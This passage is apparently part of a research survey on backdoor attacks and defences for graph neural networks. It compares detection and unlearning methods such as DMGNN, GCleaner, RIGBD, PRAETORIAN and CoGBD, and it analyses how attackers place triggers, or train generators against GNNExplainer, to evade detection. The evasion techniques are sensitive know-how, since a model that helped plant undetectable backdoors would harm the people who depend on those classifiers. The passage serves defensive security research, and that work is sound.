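| DPGBA | 92.3% | 90.9% | 94.0% |

Even the successes against GTA were expensive, because both filters lowered accuracy on clean nodes from 63% to about 39%.

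### DMGNN: searching for a change that flips the label

A trigger has to change the victim's label, even when its features look normal. *DMGNN* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect to find triggers with counterfactual explanations, which are the smallest changes to an input that change the model's prediction.

Counterfactual explanations avoid GNNExplainer's problem with triggers that have more edges than they need. If any three of a trigger's six edges are enough to produce the target label, GNNExplainer can stop after finding three, but a counterfactual explanation has to remove at least four to change the label.

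DMGNN generates its changes with a diffusion model, a type of model that learns to undo gradually added noise.

1. It starts from the original graph $G_0$ and randomly switches edges on and off over $N$ steps, which gives a series of increasingly noisy graphs $G_1, \dots, G_N$.
2. A denoising network takes a noisy graph and the original node features, and outputs a probability for every possible edge. Sampling from these probabilities gives a new graph, $\bar G_0$.
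3. Training adjusts the network until the new graphs resemble the originals but receive different labels.
4. DMGNN goes through the labels to find the target. It adds the explanation graphs for one label to nodes of other classes and checks whether their predictions consistently switch to that label. Explanation graphs for an ordinary label should do this less reliably, because nodes of other classes have important features of their own.
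5. To find the trigger itself, DMGNN starts from random graphs and denoises them repeatedly, favouring graphs that the model confidently assigns to the target label.
6. Among the candidates with a confidence of at least 0.9, it deletes the one whose removal makes the model most confident in some other label.

Two losses guide the training in step 3. The counterfactual loss rewards a change of label:

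$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\big(1 - f(\bar G_0)[\hat Y]\big)$$

Here $f(\bar G_0)[\hat Y]$ is the probability that the classifier gives the original label $\hat Y$ to the new graph. The loss falls from 3.0 to 0.11 when this probability falls from 0.95 to 0.10.

The distribution loss rewards similarity to the original graph:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(1-2\bar\beta_n+\frac{1}{N}\Big)\log D(G_0\mid G_n)$$

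$D(G_0 \mid G_n)$ is the probability that the denoising network recovers the original graph from the noisy one, and $\bar\beta_n$ is the probability that an edge has switched by step $n$. The weight in brackets is largest when there is little noise. It shrinks to $1/N$ when $\bar\beta_n$ reaches one half, because the noisy graph then contains no information about the original edges.

The total loss is $\lambda\mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_d$, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The distribution loss also helps DMGNN avoid the unfamiliar graphs that can distort fidelity tests, but DMGNN can still produce them if $\lambda$ is too large.

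Sui and colleagues tested DMGNN on the citation networks Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, and on a network from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They poisoned 3% of the training data. On Cora, DMGNN reduced the success rate of the DPGBA attack from 0.956 to 0.014, while accuracy on clean nodes fell from 0.827 to 0.811. Across all four datasets and three attacks, DMGNN reduced the success rate to between 0.005 and 0.025, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.034.

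Without the counterfactual loss, DPGBA still succeeded at a rate of 0.718 on OGB-arxiv, compared with 0.013 for the full method. This is expected because the distribution loss only trains the network to model ordinary graphs. The ablation confirms that DMGNN needs the classifier's predictions to find triggers, but it does not compare diffusion with an explainer that needs less computation. Without the search in steps 5 and 6, attack success still fell sharply, but accuracy on Pubmed was more than 20% lower than with the full method. The search therefore seems to help mostly by preserving clean parts of the graph.

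Sui and colleagues report no adaptive attack and test no clean-label attack. Clean-label attacks should be difficult for this method to detect. If a victim node already belongs to the target class, removing the trigger does not flip its label, so a counterfactual explanation also has to remove the node's ordinary evidence for that class. Attacks with several target labels would test step 4, which searches for only one target label.

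### GCleaner: removing the backdoor from a trained model

DMGNN removes triggers from data, but an owner who has downloaded a finished model may have no poisoned data to clean. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues developed GCleaner, an unlearning defence that changes the model instead. It works on whole-graph classifiers, and they leave node classification to future work. Their experiments measure the explainer's contribution separately, which makes them useful here.

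The defender has the suspect model and a few clean graphs, by default 3% of the data, but doesn't know the trigger or the target label. GCleaner first builds a substitute trigger. It uses GNNExplainer to score the nodes of each clean graph by importance, then replaces the least important ones with a small subgraph from a trained generator. Since the most important nodes stay in place, the generated subgraph has to outweigh their influence on the prediction, as a real trigger would.

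The generator learns to make the model's outputs as similar as possible for different graphs that contain the substitute. This goal is based on measurements of backdoored models, in which the average similarity between outputs for different graphs was 0.79 to 0.91 with a trigger, depending on the attack, and 0.42 to 0.50 without one. In a clean model, adding a trigger raised the similarity only from 0.37 to 0.42.

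GCleaner then trains the model to ignore the substitute:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \lVert F(G') - F(G)\rVert^2 + \lVert F(G) - F_{\text{frozen}}(G)\rVert^2$$

$G$ is a clean graph, $G'$ is the same graph with the substitute trigger, and $F$ is the output of the model under repair. The first term makes the two outputs equal. The second keeps the model close to $F_{\text{frozen}}$, a copy that the defender fine-tuned on clean data and then froze, so that the model still performs its ordinary task. Another term makes the model's node importance scores the same with and without the substitute trigger, using Grad-CAM, an explainer that computes these scores from gradients.

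Across four datasets and four attacks, GCleaner reduced attack success from 77–100% to below 7%, while accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. Attack success stayed below 10% when clean data made up only 1% of the total. When the defender had to use graphs from a different dataset, attack success on the AIDS molecules was between 9% and 13%.

Explainers therefore help with the recovery by choosing where to put the substitute trigger, which the generator designs. They do not find the attacker's trigger. The table shows how much the placement matters, averaged over the four attacks on the AIDS dataset. Similarity measures how closely the model's internal features for graphs with the substitute match those for graphs with the real trigger.

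| How GCleaner places the substitute | Similarity to the real trigger | Attack success after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.71 | 20.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.64 | 4.9% |
| PGExplainer | 0.64 | 5.6% |
| SubgraphX | 0.65 | 4.3% |

Using any of the three explainers cut the remaining attack success by about three quarters. Randomly placed substitutes were slightly more similar to the real trigger, so closer imitation cannot explain the gain. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that random placement may produce an accidental pattern that changes predictions but does not represent the backdoor.

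Adding the Grad-CAM term also lowered average attack success after unlearning from 12.0% to 4.9%. Against two of the four attacks, using GNNExplainer's scores in that term instead gave worse results than omitting the term. GNNExplainer was therefore unreliable for tracking the model's response to a trigger, although it was useful for finding unimportant nodes.

In an adaptive test on the AIDS dataset, the attacker trained the model to give dissimilar outputs for different triggered graphs, which undermines the search for a substitute. The attacker could not keep both attack success and clean accuracy high, because the backdoor works only if the model gives all triggered graphs the same label. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning the substitute cannot completely remove the backdoor under this attack.

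### RIGBD: dropping edges at random

A defender can also test a node's dependence on its surroundings without an explainer. RIGBD (ICLR 2025) runs the model many times, dropping random edges from the graph each time. It flags nodes whose predictions vary greatly, uses their labels to infer the target label, and trains the model to be less confident in that label for those nodes.

Suppose each edge has a 50% chance of being dropped. If one edge links the trigger to its victim, the victim loses the trigger in half of the runs, and its prediction switches back and forth. A clean node usually has several neighbours that support its label, so its prediction is more stable.

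The test weakens if the trigger has several links to the victim. With three links, any one of which is enough to activate the backdoor, the trigger is absent in only one run in eight. The variance of the prediction, counting the target label as 1 and any other as 0, falls from 0.25 to 0.11. On OGB-arxiv, DPGBA connects the victim to all three trigger nodes.

Published attack success rates against RIGBD vary widely. Sui and colleagues found rates between 5% and 13%. Pan and Chen (2026), who present the defence CoGBD in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, report less than 15% for attacks that add trigger nodes. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, which presents the defence PRAETORIAN, reports an average of 55%.

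The last of these papers attributes the gap to attack strength. In its tests, RIGBD reduced UGBA's success rate to 0.4% with 40 victims, but the rate was 92% with 10 victims and a different pruning threshold. The number of victims cannot fully explain the gap, though, because the CoGBD and PRAETORIAN experiments on Flickr and OGB-arxiv both used three-node triggers and the same numbers of victims, yet produced different attack success rates under RIGBD.

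| Attack | Flickr, CoGBD tests | Flickr, PRAETORIAN tests | OGB-arxiv, CoGBD tests | OGB-arxiv, PRAETORIAN tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 0.0% | 44.7% | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| UGBA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DPGBA | 9.8% | 85.7% | 0.0% | 61.5% |

The remaining differences probably come from how each group tuned the attacks and RIGBD. Whatever the cause, RIGBD's performance depends heavily on details that a defender cannot control.

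### PRAETORIAN: influence and predictability

PRAETORIAN gives every node two scores. To compute the external-influence score, it hides the features of node $i$, runs the classifier again, and measures how much the predictions for the node's neighbours change:

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Y_j\,\|\,\bar Y_j)+\mathrm{JS}(Y_j\,\|\,\bar Y_j)\Big)$$

$Y_j$ and $\bar Y_j$ are the predicted probabilities for neighbour $j$ before and after the change, and KL and JS are standard measures of the difference between probability distributions.

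The internal-correlation score measures how well a node's surroundings predict its features. PRAETORIAN trains a second network to fill in hidden features, and scores node $i$ by

$$S_{\text{int}}(i) = \frac{1}{(1-\cos(x_i, x'_i))^{3}}$$

where $x_i$ holds the real features, $x'_i$ holds the predicted ones, and the cosine is 1 for a perfect match in direction. A cosine of 0.5 gives a score of 8, and a cosine of 0.9 gives 1,000. Trigger nodes should score highly because the attacker repeats a pattern that a network can easily memorise, so part of a trigger predicts the rest.

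*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* uses two scores because a trigger can work through individual nodes or through several nodes together. It splits a trigger's total effect on the victim into the sum of its nodes' separate effects and a remainder due to their combination. If the total is large, at least one of these two parts must be large too, because it is at least half the total.

For example, suppose either of two trigger nodes alone raises the target label's score by 3, and both together raise it by 4. The separate effects add up to 6, so the remainder is −2. But hiding one node while the other stays in place lowers the score by only 1. PRAETORIAN's external-influence score uses this kind of test, so the theorem does not guarantee a high score. In 40 runs, the external score correlated at 0.66 with the exact effects of single nodes, and the internal score at 0.61 with the exact combined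 effects.

In the experiments, each score missed attacks that the other caught. On OGB-arxiv, the external score alone stopped GTA but left DPGBA with a success rate of 93%. The internal score alone stopped DPGBA but left GTA with a success rate of 96%. With both scores, neither attack succeeded.

PRAETORIAN combines the scores and passes them along the edges, so that a suspicious trigger node raises its victim's score. It then ranks the training nodes by score, finds the largest gap between neighboring scores, and flags the nodes above it as suspicious. It removes these nodes from the ordinary training data and uses them to train the model away from predicting the target label. Over four datasets and four attacks, average attack success fell from 85% to 0.55%, and average accuracy was 0.62 percentage points below that of a model trained on clean data. PRAETORIAN found 95% of the victims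 and 91% of the trigger nodes, with a precision above 98% for both.

Simply removing the detected nodes and retraining left an average attack success rate of 66%, even though few poisoned nodes remained. Pan and Chen point out that a trigger that imitates the surroundings of a target-class node can mislead a model even if it was trained on a cleaned graph and has no backdoor. The low attack success rates under DMGNN are therefore surprising if it prunes only the training data, and Sui and colleagues do not make clear whether it also prunes the test nodes.

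Of all the defences in this group, PRAETORIAN has had the most thorough adaptive testing.

- An attacker who knew the whole defence and optimised triggers against it had a success rate of 98% before the defence and 0% after it. The attack itself damaged the model, whose accuracy on clean nodes was only 68% after the defence.
- Clean-label attacks with a single trigger node per victim weaken both scores. In the hardest case, PRAETORIAN found only 28% of the victims and reduced attack success from 54% to 18%.
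- Large triggers with noisy features, attached to many victims, could keep attack success above 80% on Cora. Some of these attacks hardly affected clean accuracy, but they added so many strange nodes that simpler checks might reveal them.

Both scores fail in the third result. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* suggests checking for unusual numbers of links, but does not test whether this would stop the attack.

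### CoGBD: when the trigger is in the features

SPEAR, an attack from 2025, adds no nodes or edges. It changes a few of the victim node's own features, chosen for their importance to the model. Dropping edges therefore cannot separate the victim from the trigger. Pan and Chen found that against RIGBD, SPEAR still had success rates of 62% on Cora, 90% on Pubmed, 97% on OGB-arxiv and nearly 100% on Flickr. The PRAETORIAN paper includes no test against SPEAR. PRAETORIAN's external score measures changes in the neighbours' predictions but not in the node's own, so it might miss a trigger that mainly affects the node carrying it.

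CoGBD searches for nodes that do not fit their surroundings. Pan and Chen define feature-based homophily as the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours:

$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{feat}}(v) = \mathrm{sim}\big(x_v,\ \mathrm{AGGR}\{x_u : u \in N(v)\}\big)$$

On OGB-arxiv, the average was about 0.81 for clean nodes and 0.09 for SPEAR's victims. The gap was much smaller on Flickr, where the averages were 0.32 and 0.31. UGBA makes trigger nodes resemble their victims, and its trigger nodes averaged 0.80 on OGB-arxiv, compared with 0.83 for clean nodes.

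Pan and Chen also prove that every effective attack lowers homophily on average. The proof assumes that the attacker has to push a node's representation in a direction that conflicts with the node's neighbourhood. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

CoGBD trains a network to reconstruct each node's features and its neighbours' combined features, instead of using homophily directly. A third loss term penalises differences between the reconstructed neighbourhood and the node itself. By default, CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It cuts the edges of flagged nodes without labels, since these may be trigger nodes, and trains the classifier to be less confident in the labels of the other flagged nodes. Weights based on the errors are meant to limit the damage from false alarms.

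PRAETORIAN treats a low reconstruction error as suspicious, while CoGBD treats a high one as suspicious. Both can work because their reconstruction tasks differ. Trigger nodes can be unlike their neighbours and still be predictable from them if every trigger contains the same unusual combination.

CoGBD reduced SPEAR's success rate to 7.3% on Pubmed and to zero on the other three datasets. Against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, the highest remaining rate was 2.9%. Clean accuracy stayed close to that of an undefended model.

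However, many of the flagged nodes must have been clean. The training graph for OGB-arxiv has about 135,000 nodes, so flagging 3% gives about 4,060 suspects. SPEAR had only 565 victims, so precision was at most 14%. CoGBD is therefore better at producing a safe model than at showing an investigator which nodes the attacker changed. Pan and Chen report no adaptive attack. An obvious one to test would keep victims' features consistent with those of their neighbours.

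### What an explainer adds to direct perturbation

Explanation methods and direct tests overlap, since hiding one node and measuring the change in a prediction is a simple form of explanation. The main difference is that explainers such as GNNExplainer and DMGNN's diffusion model search over combinations of edges, while direct tests use changes fixed in advance or drawn at random.

DMGNN's counterfactual search should help most when a trigger has redundant parts. Hiding any one node has little effect in that case, and randomly dropping edges rarely removes every link at once, but a counterfactual search can remove several edges together. It also identifies the edges to delete, whereas RIGBD identifies only the victim nodes. In the one direct comparison, on Cora under the DPGBA attack, Sui and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 1.4% with DMGNN and 12.3% with RIGBD.

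But without searching for explanations, PRAETORIAN reduced the success rate of the same attack on the same dataset to 0.2%, and CoGBD reduced it to zero. PRAETORIAN handles spare parts by measuring how predictable they are, and it also locates trigger nodes. The experiments used different models and different numbers of victims, and nobody has compared DMGNN with either defence under the same conditions. Explanations are evidently not necessary for a low attack success rate, and there is no good evidence yet that explanations improve on the best direct tests in node classification.

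Direct tests are also faster than explaining every node. PRAETORIAN took 27 minutes on OGB-arxiv, and a faster version cut the detection time to 5% of the original. GNNExplainer takes about six seconds per explanation, so explaining all 135,000 training nodes would take more than nine days. Explaining only 600 nodes that a direct test had already flagged would take an hour, and an investigator could use those explanations to identify which links to cut.

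## Attackers who use explainers to place the trigger

Attackers can also use explainers to decide which part of an input to overwrite with the trigger. *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack* (Xu, Abad and Picek, 2023) describes an earlier attack on malware detectors that used an explainer to choose which features to poison. It was up to three times as successful as a greedy search that used no explanations.

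Yang and colleagues give reasons for placing a trigger on either important or unimportant parts of the graph. A model may learn the trigger more easily if it sits on important parts. A trigger on unimportant parts interferes less with what the model learns from ordinary graphs, and it may be harder to notice.

### Choosing a position with an explainer

Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) proposed both choices in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*. To attack a graph classifier, the attacker can train a clean model, use GNNExplainer to find the least important nodes in each graph, and replace them with the trigger.

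Random placement may often have much the same effect as choosing unimportant nodes, because it mostly hits those. If four of a molecule's 18 atoms carry most of the evidence for its label, a random four-atom trigger covers fewer than one of them on average and misses all four about a third of the time.

Attackers place triggers in low-importance positions to evade detection, but Downer and colleagues list this method among the attacks whose designers did not test them against any defence. Xu and colleagues also note that the 2021 paper did not confirm its assumptions about trigger position with experimental analysis.

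Later papers treat this work as a single attack but disagree on where it puts the trigger. Downer and colleagues and Yang and colleagues describe a trigger on the least important nodes. Guan and colleagues put it on the most important nodes when they tested XGBD, so their results for the "explainability-based attack" do not cover the version meant to evade detection.

### Importance before and after poisoning

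Placing the trigger on nodes that an explainer ranks as unimportant does not necessarily hide it from the defender. The attacker ranks the nodes with a clean model, before any poisoning, while the defender explains the backdoored model, which has learned to base its prediction on the trigger. Nodes that hardly affected the clean model's prediction can therefore decide the backdoored model's.

Suppose a clean model gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.92 for a molecule, and deleting the bonds among its four least important atoms lowers this by 0.02, to 0.90. That drop is the fidelity of those bonds. The attacker places the trigger among those four atoms and poisons other molecules in the same way, and the owner trains a model on the poisoned data. The backdoored model gives "not mutagenic" a probability of 0.97 for the molecule. Deleting the trigger lowers this to 0.12, so the trigger's fidelity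 is 0.85.

Placing the trigger on low-importance atoms could even make it easier to detect by fidelity, because all the evidence for the true label remains intact. A trigger on the most important atoms destroys part of that evidence, and deleting the trigger does not restore it. The table uses invented probabilities to show how this might affect the same molecule.

| Trigger position | "Not mutagenic" with trigger | "Not mutagenic" after deletion | Fidelity |
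|---|---|---|---|
| Least important atoms | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| Most important atoms | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The repair also works better in the first row. After deletion, the model there gives the molecule a high probability of being mutagenic, whereas in the second row the probability is close to one half.

The available measurements do not show whether this happens in practice. When Guan and colleagues moved the trigger from random nodes to the most important ones, the explainability score's AUC changed by at most 0.05, rising on two datasets and falling on the third. They did not test placing the trigger on the least important nodes.

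A low-importance trigger can still go undetected if the defender explains the wrong model. For example, a company might screen inputs with explanations from an older, clean model, where the trigger's nodes still look irrelevant.

A defender who filters training data by explaining a small, briefly trained model could miss a backdoor. Jiang and Li's smallest model had learned little of the backdoor when its clean accuracy peaked. A larger model later trained on the same data could still learn the backdoor, so it is safer to explain a model at least as large as the one the owner will deploy.

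### How the ranking of trigger features changes

Xu and colleagues tested how importance changes by explaining the clean model and then the backdoored one. They used node classification on the citation networks Cora and CiteSeer, where each node is a publication and each feature records whether a particular word appears in it. Their trigger was a pattern written into 5% of a node's features, about 72 of 1,433 in Cora and 185 of 3,703 in CiteSeer.

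They trained on 20% of the nodes, and poisoned 10% of those by inserting a trigger and changing the label. To place the trigger, they ranked each node's features by running GNNExplainer on the clean model, then used either the most important or the least important ones. The table gives the average attack success rate over ten runs.

| Model and data | Most important features | Least important features |
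|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 90.1% | 98.7% |
| GAT, Cora | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| GCN, CiteSeer | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| GAT, CiteSeer | 98.5% | 99.9% |

In all four cases, the attack worked better with the trigger in the least important features than in the important ones. It lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point with either placement.

The lower success on important features is surprising, since overwriting the evidence for the true label should make a prediction easier to flip. Training may explain the result. When the attacker changes a node's label, the node's original features contradict the new label, and the model can fit the new label only by learning the trigger. Overwriting the most important features removes some of that contradiction, so the model doesn't have to rely on the trigger as much.

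Xu and colleagues then ran GNNExplainer on the backdoored model and measured how many of the trigger features it ranked at the top:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|T \cap P|}{n}$$

$T$ is the set of $n$ features that hold the trigger, and $P$ is the set of the $n$ features that matter most to the backdoored model. In Cora, a recall of 0.5 means that 36 of the 72 trigger features are among the top 72. A random ranking would put about four there, a recall of 0.05.

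Most poisoned test nodes had a recall above 0.5 with both placements. For low-importance placement, this is direct evidence against the claim that the trigger evades detection, because the trigger features ranked at the bottom in the clean model and poisoning moved more than half of them to the top. Recall was generally much higher on nodes where the attack succeeded than on nodes where it failed, so explanations tended to reveal the trigger when it worked.

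The exception was the GCN on Cora with the trigger in the most important features, where recall was also high for nodes on which the attack had failed. The backdoored model gave all of these nodes their original labels. Xu and colleagues suggest that the trigger occupied positions the model already used to recognise the original class, so GNNExplainer ranked those positions highly even though the trigger had no effect.

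They checked this by doubling both sets, to 144 features each in Cora. If the model relies on the trigger, the trigger's 72 features should still rank at the top, but the next 72 in the clean ranking have no special role, so recall should fall by half. If the model still relies on the original pattern, the two rankings should still agree and recall should stay high. Recall fell by about half for the nodes on which the attack succeeded and stayed high for the others, as predicted.

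This ambiguity affects only triggers in important positions. If a feature was irrelevant to the clean model but dominates the backdoored one, no ordinary role explains its high rank. A defender with a clean model for the same task could look for features whose importance rises this way, and triggers placed in low-importance positions would produce the largest increases. Nobody appears to have tested this as a detection method.

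The experiment concerns features, and subgraph triggers may behave differently. GNNExplainer can leave out trigger edges when a few are enough to produce the target label, so recall could be lower for edges. Xu and colleagues leave graph classification to future work. Even for features, with recall slightly above 0.5, a defender who removed only the top-ranked features would leave up to half of the trigger in place and would not know that there were 72 to remove.

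### Detection results for low-importance placement

Downer and colleagues ran the missing test for subgraph triggers, comparing 159 attacks that put random triggers on low-importance nodes with their 544 attacks at random positions. The table gives F1 scores for the two single-score detectors and for the composite detector when it requires two positive measurements. The last row weights the datasets equally.

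| Dataset | Explainability score: random | Explainability score: low | XGBD: random | XGBD: low | Composite: random | Composite: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.421 | 0.335 | 0.789 | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.758 |
| AIDS | 0.576 | 0.666 | 0.708 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.826 |
| PROTEINS | 0.544 | 0.466 | 0.631 | 0.706 | 0.852 | 0.796 |
| DBLP | 0.708 | 0.641 | 0.347 | 0.661 | 0.756 | 0.784 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 0.435 | 0.438 | 0.566 | 0.604 | 0.704 | 0.654 |
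| IMDB-MULTI | 0.814 | 0.867 | 0.705 | 0.867 | 0.858 | 0.894 |
| Reported average | 0.537 | 0.569 | 0.608 | 0.741 | 0.786 | 0.797 |
| Equal weight | 0.583 | 0.569 | 0.624 | 0.730 | 0.786 | 0.785 |

All three detectors had better reported averages against low-importance placement than against random placement, but only XGBD's improvement is substantial. The other two improvements disappear when all datasets have equal weight, which suggests that they arose because the attacks were tested on different mixes of datasets.

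The composite detector's small advantage also depends on the number of positives. Overall, moving the trigger to low-importance nodes made hardly any difference to the detector. With three positives, its average F1 was 0.787 for low-importance placement and 0.809 for random placement. With two, its accuracy was 77% and 80%.

A difference in the share of triggered graphs probably did not distort the comparison. The detector's accuracy when it requires all seven measurements implies that about 48% of the scored graphs contained triggers, close to the 47% for random placement. Flagging every graph would give an F1 of about 0.65. The explainability score is below that F1 for both placements, and XGBD is above it only for low-importance placement.

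The attacks also differed in strength, which is a more serious complication. Low-importance placement succeeded about 82% of the time, compared with 66% for random placement, and stronger attacks tend to be easier to detect. This may explain much of XGBD's improvement, because XGBD flags a graph only when the model predicts the label with almost complete confidence from a small piece of the graph, and a strong trigger makes that more likely. XGBD's largest gain was on DBLP, where F1 rose from 0.347 to 0.661.

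The higher success rate may not be due to placement alone, because the two groups of attacks may also have differed in trigger size, density or other settings. Comparing attacks with equal success rates would separate the effect of placement from that of attack strength.

Halving the poisoning rate to 10% of the training graphs gives a partial check. The composite detector's F1 with two positives was 0.76 for both placements, although low-importance attacks still succeeded more often (80% against 63%). If stronger attacks are easier to detect, low-importance placement could provide some concealment that the higher success rate cancels out, but the effect would have to be small.

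Downer and colleagues attribute the detector's success to the shape of the triggers, which remain random and artificial wherever the attacker puts them. Shape seems to be only part of the reason, judging by their count of how often each measurement contributed when exactly two were positive. Against low-importance placement, the elbow of the explainer's loss curve contributed most often, with 17.6% of the total. The two degree variances, which depend most directly on shape, had the lowest shares, at 10.7% and 11.6%. The differences from an equal share of 14.3% are modest, but they fit the view that the explainer finds the trigger because the backdoored model depends on it.

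Motif-Backdoor was harder to detect. Its trigger is a small connection pattern, which, as Yang and colleagues describe it, is placed where node-importance scores are highest. In the tests by Downer and colleagues, the average F1 was 0.286 for the explainability score and 0.193 for XGBD. The composite detector reached 0.707 with two positives.

The attack succeeded about 71% of the time, slightly more often than attacks with random triggers, so a weak attack does not explain these low scores. The trigger's position may be one reason, since deleting a trigger that has overwritten the original evidence produces less contrast. The triggers also had only three or four nodes and resembled natural patterns, which may have lowered the scores further. The scores come from only 26 attacks.

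Even the composite detector's result is less impressive than it looks. By the same calculation as before, about 58% of the scored graphs contained triggers, so flagging every graph would give an F1 of 0.73. Still, the detector's accuracy was 70%, compared with 58% for flagging every graph.

### Explainers that choose features and edges to change

Some attacks on node classification use an explainer both to place the trigger and to weaken the original evidence about the victim node. Yang and colleagues describe one that Chen and colleagues presented at the TrustCom conference in 2022. A generator trained together with the model writes the trigger into the victim node's most important features. The attack also removes edges that an explainer identifies as critical, which reduces the influence of the node's neighbours.

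An attack that removes edges is harder to repair, because cutting the trigger's links no longer recovers the original graph. The defender would have to restore the missing edges and overwritten features.

*Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ABARC, which works similarly. For node classification, GNNExplainer selects the victim's most important features, and the attack sets them all to the same value within the normal range. It also removes the altered node's edges to dissimilar neighbours. The trigger covers 30% of the features, or 430 in Cora, about six times as many as in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

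On Cora, CiteSeer and Flickr, ABARC's success rate was at least 95.8% with each of three types of graph network, while clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Dong and colleagues then applied randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a majority vote over predictions on randomly thinned versions of the input. ABARC's success rate stayed above 99%, while GTA's fell to between 80% and 89% and UGBA's to between 73% and 85%.

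They also ran the feature attack of Xu, Xue and Picek, choosing important features with an explainer called GraphLIME. The attack succeeded 41% of the time against a GCN on CiteSeer, while Xu and colleagues reported 98% for a trigger in the most important features on the same dataset and type of model. The experiments differed in explainer, amount of training data and other settings. These differences evidently affected the success rate far more than the choice between important and unimportant positions, which changed it by only one or two percentage points in Xu and colleagues' CiteSeer results.

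In attacks on whole-graph classifiers, Dong and colleagues choose the trigger's nodes at random instead of using an explainer, arguing that triggers on important nodes are easy to detect. The trigger changes the features of 20% of the nodes but no edges. With access to 1% of the data (20 of the 2,000 graphs in the AIDS dataset), the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on three datasets, and at least 94% of the time after randomized smoothing.

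These tests included only two defences, randomized smoothing and Neural Cleanse, which searches for an unusually small change that makes a model assign inputs to one label. Neither uses an explainer, so it is unknown whether ABARC can evade explanation-based detectors.

Its design suggests which measurements would work poorly on the whole-graph version. The graph's degree variance stays the same because no edges change. Connectivity may be low even if the explainer finds the trigger, since randomly chosen nodes are often far apart. An explainer that returns one small connected subgraph could cover only part of the trigger. The explainability score and prediction confidence should still change if the model depends on the altered features and the explainer scores nodes or features. An edge mask would not be enough because the trigger has no edges to identify.

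Yang and colleagues also describe MLGB, a 2024 attack on node classification that uses explainers to choose positions for several triggers, each with its own target label. DMGNN, which looks for a single target label, might miss some of these triggers.

### Labels that do not match their class's explanation

An attacker cannot hide a changed label by choosing where to place the trigger. Xu and Picek point out that a defender could use GNNExplainer to collect the subgraphs that typically explain each class, and then flag as an outlier any training graph that lacks the typical subgraphs of its labelled class. A mutagenic molecule that an attacker has relabelled "not mutagenic" should be flagged, because most of its structure still belongs to the mutagenic class.

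Placing the trigger on low-importance nodes is a poor choice against such a check. It preserves the original class's most important structure, so the graph still resembles a typical member of that class but has the label of another. Placing the trigger on the most important nodes would remove some of that structure, but it would not add the structure typical of the target class.

A clean-label attack avoids the mismatch because its poisoned graphs belong to the target class and still contain that class's typical subgraphs, unless the trigger overwrites them. A clean-label attacker could therefore place the trigger on unimportant nodes for a different reason, to keep those subgraphs intact. Xu and Picek used random nodes instead.

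Xu and Picek's attack had success rates of 88% against a GCN and 85% against a GIN on MUTAG. On NCI1, a set of compounds tested against cancer cells, the rate was 98% for both models. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. They showed that a clean-label attack can succeed, but left to future work whether it evades a filtering check that catches other attacks.

The check would have weaknesses even against relabelled graphs. A class defined by the absence of some pattern may have no typical subgraph. The defender also needs a clean model to produce the class explanations. Xu and Picek suggest that their attack works because the model adds the trigger to the subgraphs it associates with the target class. Explanations from a backdoored model could therefore include the trigger among the target class's typical subgraphs, and relabelled graphs would pass the check because they contain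 it.

The two single-score detectors do not use this check, but both were somewhat less effective against clean-label attacks in tests by Downer and colleagues. Average F1 was 0.506 for the explainability score and 0.571 for XGBD, compared with 0.537 and 0.608 for random triggers with changed labels. The true decline may be larger. If 87% of the scored graphs contained triggers, as the composite detector's accuracy implies, an F1 of 0.506 with few false alarms means the detector found only about a third of them. These attacks succeeded only 55% of the time, so weak triggers may explain some of the misses.

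An attacker who changes a graph's label can also try to add evidence for the new label. Yang and colleagues describe an explanatory subgraph attack (*Neural Networks*, 2024) whose trigger contains structure and node features associated with the target label. The attack also alters the information that explains the graph's original label, while largely preserving the graph's statistical properties. The aim is to strengthen the link between trigger and label and to make the change look reasonable.

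Such a graph could pass a check for typical subgraphs even if the defender used a clean model. But real evidence for the target label may also change a clean model's prediction, so some of the attack's success might not depend on the backdoor. Running the same triggered graphs through a clean model would measure that share.

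## Triggers and models trained to mislead explainers

Placing a trigger on nodes that an explainer rates as unimportant does little to hide it, because the attacker runs the explainer before the model has learned the trigger. A better-prepared attacker would run the explainer on a model that already contains the backdoor and keep changing the trigger until the trigger's edges get low scores. Downer and colleagues built such an attack to test their composite detector.

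### A trigger generator trained against GNNExplainer

The attacker in this test trains a generator, which is a graph network that chooses new edges to add to a graph. The attacker also trains a surrogate classifier that stands in for the victim's model. Training penalises the generator when GNNExplainer gives high mask values to the edges it added. The attacker retrains the surrogate on the newly poisoned graphs, so the generator learns to evade explanations of a backdoored model. The trigger keeps the original edges and does not have to form a compact cluster, so the altered graph looks much like the clean one.

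These triggers worked about as often as random ones. The attack success rate was 0.61 at a poisoning rate of 20% and 0.67 at 10%, compared with 0.66 and 0.63 for random triggers, so attack strength cannot explain much of the difference in detection. The table gives average F1 scores for the composite detector when it requires two positive measurements. It includes TRAP, whose triggers use gradients to transfer between models but do not target an explainer. The last column again gives the share of triggered graphs, inferred from the detector's accuracy when it requires all seven measurements.

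| Attack | Composite detector | XGBD | Explainability score | Flagging every graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random triggers | 0.786 | 0.608 | 0.537 | 0.64 |
| TRAP | 0.790 | 0.450 | 0.617 | 0.72 |
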